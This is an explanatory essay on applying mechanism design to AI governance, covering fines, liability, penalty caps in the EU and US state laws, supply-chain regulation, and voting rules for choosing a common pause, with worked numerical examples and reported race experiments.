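# Limits on designing AI governance schemes where safe behavior is a dominant strategy

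## What the designer wants and what developers keep private

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for participants who hold private information and follow their own interests. Economists have used it to design auctions, regulate monopolies and finance public goods such as clean air or national security. AI governance raises a similar problem. A regulator would like rules under which each AI developer does best by being safe and honest, whatever its rivals do, know or believe. Safe behavior is then a *dominant strategy*, and the regulator does not have to work out how developers will second-guess one another. How close a designer can come to that goal depends on what else the designer wants and how much only the developers know.

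A developer here is a company or state that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Several developers compete, and each decides how fast to go and how much to spend on safety, which includes testing, security and holding back a release. If only one developer is cautious, it may lose ground to the others. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

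The designer is whoever writes the rules, whether a national regulator, a treaty body, or the developers by agreement. All three have a part in the September 2026 proposals to slow frontier development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed putting safety ahead of growth that month.

### What a developer knows privately

Economists call a participant's private information its *type*. A developer's type has three parts.

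One kind of private information is capability, meaning what a developer's systems can do and how soon it will have better ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A developer that has just trained such a model can test its hacking skills in-house, while rivals and regulators must guess at those skills until the developer demonstrates them.

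Developers also have private information about the cost of being safe, which includes staff, computing time, lost sales and delay. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The postponement is public, but only OpenAI is in a position to know what it gives up by waiting, and it would have reason to overstate the sum if a regulator offered compensation.

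The last part is the developer's belief about risk and the evidence for it. Amodei expects that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks and that serious risks from AI autonomy may come not long after. Outsiders can read this statement but cannot see the internal test results behind it or how confident he is. Unlike a cost figure, evidence about risk also changes what caution is worth to all the other developers, as when one developer's tests show that a training method is dangerous.

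Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that providers keep their datasets, model architectures, weights and training procedures private, and that trade-secret law often hinders disclosure. They treat AI regulation as mechanism design for one provider at a time, assuming that no provider's outcome depends on what the others do. That assumption doesn't hold for racing developers, because they affect one another. A designer then has to specify what each developer expects the others to do, and there are several ways to do so.

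### Mechanisms, and how developers respond to them

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns developers' reports or actions into a decision and payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system: participants send messages, and a rule announced beforehand assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. For AI the decision might be a testing standard or a limit on the speed of development. The payments, or *transfers*, include taxes, fines, subsidies and rebates. Much of the theory assumes that a developer's payoff is simply the value it places on the decision plus its transfer,

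u = v(d, θ) + t,

where d is the decision, θ (theta) the developer's type and t the transfer, which is negative when the developer pays.

A small example shows how predictions about behavior can differ. Two developers each choose to be safe or to go fast. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn 10 each. If only one goes fast, it earns 12 and the safe one earns 5. Being safe costs a low-cost developer 1 and a high-cost developer 4. Each developer knows only its own cost. The table shows how much a developer gains by going fast rather than being safe, before any fine.

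| | Rival is safe | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer | 3 | 6 |
| High-cost developer | 6 | 9 |

Every entry is positive, so without a fine everyone goes fast. Suppose the regulator can see who goes fast and fines them.

A *dominant strategy* is one that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other developers do. With a fine of 9, being safe is dominant for both types because no entry in the table exceeds 9, so neither developer has to think about its rival. The definition allows ties. Börgers and Li (2018) point out in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* that mechanism designers use "dominant" slightly differently from game theory textbooks, which distinguish "weakly" and "strictly" dominant strategies.

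With a fine of 5, a high-cost developer goes fast whatever its rival does, since it gains at least 6. A low-cost developer should be safe if its rival is safe, since going fast would gain it only 3, and go fast if its rival goes fast, since it would then gain 6. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each participant's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Two low-cost developers who know each other's costs and do not randomize have two Nash equilibria: both are safe, which the fine makes possible, or both go fast.

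Developers do not, however, know each other's costs. In a *Bayesian equilibrium* each does best on average, given its beliefs about the others' types and given that they follow their equilibrium strategies. Let p be the probability that a low-cost developer assigns to its rival also having low costs, and suppose that low-cost developers are safe. Going fast then brings an average gain of

3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p.

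The developer stays safe only if this is no more than the fine of 5, which requires p to be at least one third. A rumor that lowers p from a half to a quarter would make the developer stop behaving safely, even though nobody's costs have changed.

Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, formally distinguish dominant strategies from Nash equilibrium strategies. A developer's strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative against every combination of strategies the others might choose. In a Nash equilibrium, it has to do so only against the combination they do choose.

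### Safe conduct and honest reports

The fine in the example applies to conduct, which the regulator could see. Getting developers to report honestly what the regulator cannot see is a separate problem. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, distinguishes *adverse selection*, the problem of getting people to share private information honestly, from *moral hazard*, the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires when others cannot easily monitor what they do.

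A scheme can make safe behavior dominant without making honest reporting dominant, and vice versa. Suppose the regulator keeps the fine at 9 and also reimburses whatever safety cost a developer reports. Being safe is still dominant, but honesty is not, because a low-cost developer collects 4 instead of 1 by claiming high costs, whatever its rival reports. Now suppose the regulator imposes no fine and asks developers about their costs but never uses the answers. Honest reporting is then dominant (counting ties), because no developer can gain by lying, but they all go fast.

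How much the designer needs developers' reports depends on the rule. A flat fine for conduct that inspectors can observe requires no reports, but a speed limit meant to reflect the danger of the leading systems or the losses from delay requires a lot of information that only developers have. Economists call a mechanism *strategy-proof* when reporting one's type honestly is a dominant strategy.

### The revelation principle

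According to the *revelation principle*, any outcome that developers reach in equilibrium under some mechanism can also be reached under a *direct mechanism*, in which they report their types and honest reporting is an equilibrium. This limits what a designer can gain by inferring types from developers' choices, for example in an auction of development permits or a negotiation in several rounds, instead of asking for them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973; several economists, including Myerson, later extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

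To prove this for dominant strategies, suppose that under the original rules each developer has a dominant strategy s(θ), where θ is its type. The designer now asks each developer to state its type and plays the matching strategy for it under the old rules. If a developer of type θ falsely states θ′, the designer plays s(θ′) for it. The developer could have chosen s(θ′) before, and s(θ′) was never better for it than s(θ), whatever the others did. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy in the new arrangement, and the outcomes are the same as in the old one.

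This is why an impossibility proof need only consider direct mechanisms. Any scheme that reaches a goal in dominant strategies can be converted into a strategy-proof direct mechanism that reaches the same goal. So if no such mechanism exists, no scheme can reach that goal in dominant strategies. The theorist only has to check whether some type would ever gain from a false report, and doesn't have to examine every treaty or licensing system that someone might invent.

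The revelation principle is less useful to a designer who wants reassurance that a scheme will work. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that people often read it as a sufficient condition when it is only a necessary one, since honest reporting may be just one of several equilibria and not the most plausible. Laffont and Maskin add that even when honesty is dominant, a participant may have a dishonest strategy that is also dominant and leads to a different outcome. Neither point offers a way around an impossibility theorem, which needs only the necessary condition. Myerson's version assumes a trustworthy mediator who hears each report in confidence, but that doesn't offer a way around the theorem either, because an AI regulator that leaks or breaks its word has at least as hard a problem.

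### Why a designer would want dominance

To predict conduct under the fine of 5, the regulator would have to know p, one company's belief about another's secrets. Frontier developers guard their capabilities closely and have little information about a foreign rival's costs or how seriously it takes the risks. One developer's best choice may also depend on what its rival believes about it. Hammond shows that the outcome of a mechanism generally depends on this whole chain of beliefs, and that the main exception is when everyone has a dominant strategy. In that case, as Börgers and Li put it, participants need not think about the motives of others or even about whether the others are rational.

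The risk of leaks gives the designer another reason to want a dominant strategy. Myerson gives an example of a sale in which the object is equally likely to be worth $0 or $80 to the seller, and equally likely to be worth $100 or $20 to the buyer. Under one plan, honesty is an equilibrium. A seller who values the object at $0 expects $33.33 from telling the truth and the same from posing as an $80 seller, provided the seller hasn't seen the buyer's report. If that seller learns that the buyer reported $100, honesty yields $50, while lying yields an average of $66.67, from a five-in-six chance of selling at $80. Honesty in equilibrium can thus depend on reports staying secret, which is a lot to assume when companies and states have strong motives to spy on one another. If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is the best reply to every possible report, so learning the actual report gives no one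 a reason to lie.

Economists had these worries before anyone applied the theory to AI. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, recount the long-standing complaint that theoretically optimal mechanisms are too sensitive to details the designer will not know, and Robert Wilson's call in the 1980s for "belief-free" trading rules. There is also formal support for using dominant strategies to address this complaint, at least in simple settings. Zhou (2025) shows that dominant-strategy voting rules are robustly optimal for choosing between two alternatives without transfers when the designer is unsure what the participants believe about each other.

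Some experimental evidence suggests that reactions to rivals matter in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the ceiling from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict that choice, but their opponent's previous move did. The finding about opponents' moves is suggestive at best, because it comes from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, none of whom ran an AI company. It fits the worry that a scheme which works only when developers expect caution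 from each other could break down after one bad round. Whether people recognize and follow a dominant strategy when they have one is a separate experimental question.

Requiring safety to be a dominant strategy limits the designer's options. In the example, a fine of 6 is enough to make universal safety an equilibrium, because nobody gains more than 6 by going fast against a safe rival, but making safety dominant takes a fine of 9. Börgers and Li warn more generally that for many problems the class of dominant-strategy mechanisms is small and all of them are rather unattractive.

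### Five requirements

A designer who insists on dominance will usually want other things as well. Five requirements come up again and again:

- Dominance: safe conduct, honest reporting, or both, are best for each developer whatever the others do.
- Efficiency: the scheme selects the decision with the largest total value to everyone counted, before transfers. Whom to count is a choice, and a total that leaves out the public will tend to favor speed.
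- Budget balance: transfers among the participants sum to zero, so that no money enters from outside or leaves. This matters most to a treaty body or an industry agreement with no treasury behind it.
- Participation: each developer is at least as well off inside the scheme as outside it. A government can compel companies on its own territory, but a treaty body cannot compel a state to join.
- Affordable penalties: no developer owes more than it can pay and the designer can collect. If the law in the example capped fines at 8, a high-cost developer would go fast whenever it expected its rival to.

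Some of these are easy to satisfy together. A single speed limit that ignores all reports gives nobody a reason to lie and moves no money between developers. But it is inefficient, because the limit will be wrong whenever developers' capabilities, costs or evidence differ from what the designer guessed. The impossibility theorems of mechanism design establish which combinations of the five cannot hold at once, and under which assumptions about types and payoffs.

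## Making safe conduct dominant with fines, taxes and liability

A regulator that can see which developers are unsafe can make safe behavior a dominant strategy with a large enough fine. The size of the fine needed depends on how much a developer gains by being unsafe and how likely inspectors are to catch it.

### A fine for one unsafe move

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han uses the same payoffs as a 2026 experiment in which AI models play the two companies. The table shows what a company earns in one round.

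| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from a contest over 4 points. The companies divide the points in proportion to their speed, which is 1 for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe, and a safe company loses 1 point for its caution. A company that switches to Unsafe keeps that point and takes another 0.4 from its rival, so it gains 1.4 whatever the rival does. A fine above 1.4, charged every time a company chooses Unsafe, therefore makes Safe dominant in a single round.

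*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to as many as five companies. With three to five companies, the gain varies a little with the rivals' choices but stays between about 1.2 and 1.4, so the same fine still works.

If inspectors catch only some unsafe development, the fine has to rise in proportion. A developer that cares about its average earnings stays safe when

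q × F > 1.4,

where q is the probability of detection and F the fine. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 5.6. Mistakes push it higher still. If inspectors also wrongly fine safe developers 5 percent of the time, being unsafe adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of a fine, which must then exceed 7.

The probability of detection may depend on whether rivals are safe. Suppose inspectors catch a lone unsafe developer half the time, but when both developers are unsafe, they have to divide their attention and catch each only a quarter of the time. With a fine of 4, a developer whose rival is safe expects to pay 2 for being unsafe, which is more than the 1.4 it gains. If its rival is unsafe, it expects to pay only 1. Safety is then no longer dominant, and both developers being unsafe is an equilibrium. To restore dominance, the regulator has to set the fine high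 enough to deter unsafe conduct even when detection is least likely.

### What the race prize adds

The experimental race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has advanced furthest at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies get 50 each.

If a company and its rival are both safe throughout, they tie and the company collects 50 points. One unsafe move would put the company half a step ahead and double its prize to 100. Because that move gains the company 51.4 points, a fine must exceed 51.4 points to deter it if detection is certain, or 205.6 points if the chance of detection is 25 percent.

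These sums leave out the risk of a setback, which can wipe out a player's earnings from the race. That risk hardly deters a single unsafe move, which is worth about 40 points in a nine-round race even at the experiments' highest risk setting.

A dominant strategy has to be best against every plan a rival might follow, including strange ones. Suppose a rival starts safe, stays safe if the company's first move is unsafe, and otherwise switches to unsafe for good. Over nine rounds, a company that is always safe would earn 5.8 points and lose the race. With one unsafe move at the start, it would earn 110.4, so the fine for that move would have to exceed 104.6, which is more than the prize. A regulator might reasonably ignore such a strange rival, but its scheme would then depend on an assumption about how rivals behave.

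Changing the prize may be easier than raising the fine. If both companies received 50 points regardless of which finished first, the gain from an unsafe move would fall back to 1.4.

### How people and AI models played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Participants saw their rival's moves and position after every round. Only winners and tied players could suffer the setback. Its probability was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe.

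From the second round on, participants acted unsafely 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent ceiling and 56 percent of the time under each of the 60 and 90 percent ceilings. The drop is modest but statistically significant. This pattern differs from the theoretical prediction, which comes from comparing four simple strategies. Under the 10 and 60 percent ceilings, the strategies that open with an unsafe move are in equilibrium. Under the 90 percent ceiling, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Always being safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can win with one unsafe move.

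The setback resembles an uncertain penalty, so the results give a regulator reason to doubt that developers will change course once a penalty passes a calculated threshold. But the comparison is loose, because a fine would also apply to losers, while players in the experiment could avoid the setback by staying behind. The prize also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to the prize.

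Pham and colleagues tested seven AI models in the two-player race, with 60 player histories for each. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for the human participants. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, but it chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk setting and almost never at the highest. Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 to 27 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 84 to 87 percent, and neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

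These rates are weak evidence of how AI companies would respond to a fine. In the models tested with different descriptions of the company's executive, moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Pham and colleagues tested outside the main group, recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A regulator who tested a penalty on simulated developers could get opposite answers by changing the model or the prompt.

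### One fine for developers with different costs

In the race, every company loses 1 point by being safe, whereas real developers have different safety costs that only they know. If being safe costs a developer c, it gains c + 0.4 from one unsafe move, ignoring the prize. A single fine for all developers has to exceed the largest of these gains, which the regulator doesn't know.

One response is to set the fine far above any plausible gain from unsafe conduct. If inspectors never make mistakes, every developer is safe and nobody pays the fine. If inspectors do make mistakes, safe developers sometimes have to pay it, which may discourage them from joining a voluntary scheme. A huge fine also enforces the required level of safety whether or not that level is worth its cost. If one developer can meet a standard cheaply and another can meet it only by abandoning a valuable product, the fine pushes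 both to comply.

### Charging for expected harm

A regulator can allow for such differences without knowing anyone's costs, by charging each developer for the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose a developer can choose among three levels of safety, with a 5, 1.5 or 0.5 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. The regulator then charges the expected harm, which is $50 million, $15 million or $5 million. The table shows how two developers would respond (in millions of dollars).

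| Safety level | Charge | A's safety cost | A's total | B's safety cost | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Middle | 15 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| High | 5 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 30 |

Developer A chooses the middle level and Developer B the highest. The regulator needs to know the harm at each level and observe which level each developer chooses, but it doesn't need to know their costs. As long as total harm is the sum of the harms each developer causes, and a developer's costs don't depend on its rivals, a rival's choices can't change any number in the table. Each developer therefore has a dominant strategy, even though its costs are private.

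The outcome is efficient because each developer minimizes the sum of its safety cost and the harm it causes, but it isn't as safe as possible. Developer A stops at the middle level and leaves $10 million of expected harm that it could have prevented for another $25 million. People who think the public should never bear such a risk, or that $1 billion badly understates the damage, will want a higher charge or a minimum standard. The charge gives developers a reason to act on the regulator's estimate of harm, even if that estimate is wrong.

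In a race, the charge also has to cover harm to rivals. Of the 1.4 points that a company gains by an unsafe move, 0.4 comes from its rival, so the two companies together gain only 1 point. Suppose the move also causes the public an expected harm of 1.2. The harm then exceeds the joint gain, but a charge of 1.2 won't stop the move, because the company still comes out 0.2 ahead. A charge of 1.6, which includes the rival's loss, will stop it. The prize makes this correction much larger, because a company that breaks a tie takes 50 points from its rival.

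### When harm depends on what rivals do

The additive result no longer holds when one developer's carelessness weakens another's precautions. Suppose a rival publishes a technique that defeats most of the safeguards in use. Developer A's expected harm at the three levels might then be 50, 40 and 35 instead of 50, 15 and 5. If developers are charged for the actual harm, A's totals become 50, 60 and 80, and B's become 50, 60 and 60. Both now prefer the lowest level. Each developer's best choice depends on its rival's conduct, so neither has a dominant strategy.

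The regulator could ignore the rival's conduct and always charge 50, 15 and 5. Safety would be dominant again, but the charge would match the harm only if the rival was careful. If the rival was careless, A would spend $20 million to prevent $10 million of harm. To set the right charge in advance, the regulator would have to predict how careful each developer will be, which depends on the costs the regulator can't see.

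A disaster that strikes every developer raises a further difficulty. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Success brings a prize V, and failure costs each player D, whoever deployed. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

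Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. A player then wants to lead once the prize exceeds 12.5. Leading has a negative expected payoff until the prize reaches 37.5, and deployment raises the two players' combined expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this region because the prize must be larger to justify the risk, while the point at which players start racing stays the same.

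The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same risk. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. How much fear of disaster restrains developers therefore depends partly on whether they believe their own restraint would stop anyone else.

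Tan also considers a player that thinks its rival is less safe. In the example, if the rival's chance of success is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the smallest prize for which the player wants to lead falls from 12.5 to 6.25, because the player would rather take the risk itself than leave it to a more careless rival. Its decision again depends on the rival's conduct, but this time a larger disaster makes it more eager to race.

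One remedy is to make the leader alone liable for an extra sum if deployment fails. This sum appears only in the leader's payoff, so it doesn't cancel. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, the two players' combined loss, raises the racing threshold to the level at which deployment benefits them jointly. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. Sharing the prize also raises it. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, the threshold would double to 25 without any liability.

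### Developers that cannot pay

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can lose. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this *judgment-proof problem* in 1986.

Suppose Developers A and B face liability after a disaster instead of a charge in advance, and each has assets of $200 million. Neither can lose more than that, even if a disaster causes $1 billion in damage. From the lowest safety level to the highest, their expected payments are $10 million, $3 million and $1 million. Adding safety costs brings the totals to $10 million, $23 million and $46 million for A, and $10 million, $23 million and $26 million for B. The lowest level is now dominant for both. A would need about $571 million in assets before it chose the middle level, and B would need about $556 million before it chose the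 highest.

A developer's ability to pay a fine may also depend on its rivals. In the experimental race, a company that always acts safely against an unsafe rival ends with an average of 5.4 points, too little to pay a fine of 51.4. A developer that has fallen behind in a real race may likewise have little left to lose, which weakens the penalty when the developer is most tempted to catch up.

Charging in advance makes the sums more manageable, since a developer that can't pay $1 billion after a disaster may be able to pay $50 million before one. But the regulator then has to observe the level of safety and estimate the probability of disaster, whereas a court can wait to see whether a disaster happens. Compulsory insurance would shift much of that estimation to insurers, though their funds are also limited. The regulator could also pay developers to be safe. A subsidy of more than 1.4 points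 per safe round affects the choice in the same way as a fine of that size, and it works on a developer with no assets, but someone has to fund it.

Liability after the fact fails for the largest disasters, since there may be no court left to enforce it. Tan proposes that developers post collateral before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the money by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In effect, this is a fine for observable conduct, paid in advance. Tan concedes that collateral of twice the cost of global ruin would exceed the balance sheet of any company or state. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for racing, and the full amount may be feasible for severe disasters that people survive.

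### Legal limits on penalties

Current laws cap penalties well below what many developers could pay. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It can fine only providers that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate as well as dissuasive.

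California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), violations include failing to publish required documents, report an incident or follow the developer's own safety framework. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while the bill was in progress, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

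New York similarly cut the maximum penalties in its RAISE Act. An amendment reduced them to a tenth of the original amounts, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026).

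Both states define a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The European cap is much higher, at about 11 days' turnover for a large company. But with a 25 percent chance of detection, even the maximum European fine averages less than three days' turnover. A developer that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model several weeks early would still gain by breaking the rules.

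The state caps are also small compared with the harm the laws are meant to prevent. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer's conduct added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss, a charge equal to the expected harm would reach California's $1 million cap. In the earlier example, Developer A moves from the lowest to the middle level of safety only if the move saves it more than $20 million in penalties. California's cap is a twentieth of that amount, while the European cap exceeds $20 million for companies with turnover above roughly $667 million.

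These comparisons understate the total pressure on developers, because one course of conduct may involve several violations, and developers also face private lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The state penalties may be enough for their narrower purpose, which is to get developers to publish documents and report incidents. But a developer that can be fined for breaking its own safety framework also has a reason to promise less in it. On their own, penalties of this size can make safe development dominant only for developers that have little to gain from being unsafe.

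### Regulating only part of the supply chain

A penalty that makes one company safer can lead another to do less work on safety. In many AI products, a frontier developer builds a general model and a specialist adapts it to a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

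In the simplest model, the developer first raises safety from zero, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds, and the two share revenue equal to the final level of safety. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can now add no safety, knowing that the specialist has to supply the full 0.49 or leave the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, so the loss can be as much as a quarter of the original level.

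Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some weak requirement that backfires. They also find that requirements for both companies can help everyone. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Each would like the other to invest more but can't rely on a promise, so both gain when the law requires the investment.

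A later model, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), doesn't produce the backfiring effect. In it, one model provider serves several competing firms, and safety comes from additional training data. Each firm has a target for total safety that depends on what accidents cost it, and it makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. A requirement below the target changes nothing, because the firms would meet it anyway. A requirement above the target raises total safety without reducing the provider's investment. A requirement for the provider alone doesn't lower total safety either.

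Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining among the companies. The models also differ in when the companies negotiate. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, they agree on how to share revenue before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves the safety work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate fees after the provider has invested, and firms that have to do more safety work themselves will pay less for the provider's model.

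Whether a weak rule backfires would then depend on contracts and on how readily firms make up for a provider's neglect. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risks. Firms can correct many of these failures with more training, but they can do nothing about a provider that lets someone steal its model's weights. A regulator concerned about theft therefore has to penalize the provider.

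## Choosing a common safety rule without payments

Someone has to choose a safety rule before a fine can enforce it. When the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Berkowitz noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" means. By December, Dario Amodei was proposing that developers pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Other developers may want a longer pause, a shorter one or none.

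Suppose developers must all follow one rule and no payments are allowed, perhaps because payments between rivals would look like a cartel. The regulator asks each developer which rule it wants and combines the answers by a method announced beforehand. Developers then have a reason to misreport what they want.

### How a developer gains by misreporting

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes several candidate rules. One is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another is a pair of quotas that would require developers to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. A third is an age limit, under which developers may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

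Suppose three developers vote on these options. Each names one, the option with the most votes wins, and the pause wins any tie. Developer 1 votes for the pause and Developer 2 for the quotas. Developer 3 likes the age limit best, the quotas next and the pause least. If it votes honestly, each option gets one vote and the pause wins, so it does better by voting for the quotas, which then win two votes to one.

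If Developer 1 had voted for the age limit, though, Developer 3 would have done best to vote honestly, because the age limit would have won. Developer 3's best vote depends on its rivals' votes, so it has no dominant strategy.

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes the harm such voting can do in an election of the same form. An option that nearly everyone likes may lose because each voter expects it to do badly, and nobody finds out afterwards how popular it was. A regulator that held the vote partly to learn what developers want would then be misinformed.

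### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the voting system does not solve the problem, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s. Their theorem applies when developers may rank the options in any order, at least three outcomes are possible, and the rule does not involve chance. Under these conditions, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same developer always gets its favorite of the possible outcomes, whatever the others report.

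Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved more generally that among procedures without chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every participant a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. The result also applies to procedures in which developers score the options or bargain in rounds.

The proof is easiest to follow with two developers and a strategy-proof rule that can choose any of the three options above. Once Developer 1's report is fixed, the options that Developer 2 can still bring about form its menu. The rule must always choose Developer 2's favorite option from this menu, because otherwise Developer 2 could gain by reporting something else.

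Developer 1's favorite option is always on that menu. Some pair of reports leads to that option. If Developer 2 submits its report from that pair, Developer 1 can get its favorite, so an honest report from Developer 1 must get it too. So when both developers have the same favorite, the rule chooses it. A similar argument shows that the menu depends only on which option Developer 1 ranks first.

Now suppose the menu contains the pause and the quotas but not the age limit when Developer 1 puts the pause first. Suppose also that Developer 1 ranks the age limit second and the quotas last, while Developer 2 ranks the age limit first and the quotas second. Developer 2 then gets the quotas, which Developer 1 likes least. If Developer 1 had falsely put the age limit first, both developers would have ranked it first and it would have won. Developer 1 gains by lying, so a strategy-proof rule cannot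 produce a menu of two options.

The menu must therefore contain either only Developer 1's favorite, in which case Developer 1 decides, or all three options, in which case Developer 2 decides. Which developer decides cannot depend on Developer 1's favorite, because Developer 1 would then sometimes misstate its favorite to keep the power to decide. One of the two is therefore a dictator, and induction extends this result to any number of developers.

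### Two options, or a lottery

Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two possible outcomes, because voting for the option a developer likes less can only help that option win. But someone has to choose the two options, and if the developers also do this by voting, the whole procedure has three or more possible outcomes and the theorem applies again.

Using a lottery helps only a little. Conitzer and Walsh report a 1977 theorem of Gibbard's that a strategy-proof lottery can only choose among voting rules that each either count a single developer's vote or have at most two possible outcomes. For example, the regulator could draw one developer at random and adopt its favorite option. Honest voting is then a dominant strategy and every developer has an equal chance of being drawn, but the safety rule for a whole industry depends on the draw.

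### Taking the median

The theorem assumes that developers may rank the options in any order, which is too broad for some decisions. A developer that thinks a three-month pause is ideal will probably prefer six months to twelve. Its preferences are *single-peaked* if it has one favorite length and likes a pause less as the length moves away from that favorite in either direction.

Amodei's argument suggests why a developer might think this way. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, because beyond that point the rivals pull ahead. A developer that values caution and accepts this argument would welcome each extra month of delay up to the length of the lead and dislike each month after it.

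Suppose five developers prefer pauses of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and the regulator adopts the median, which is 3. If the developer that wants 12 months reports 50, the median is still 3. The developer that wants 6 can change the result only by reporting less than 3, which would shorten the pause and leave that developer worse off. A developer can move the median only away from its own favorite, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. The regulator doesn't need to know how anyone ranks the other lengths.

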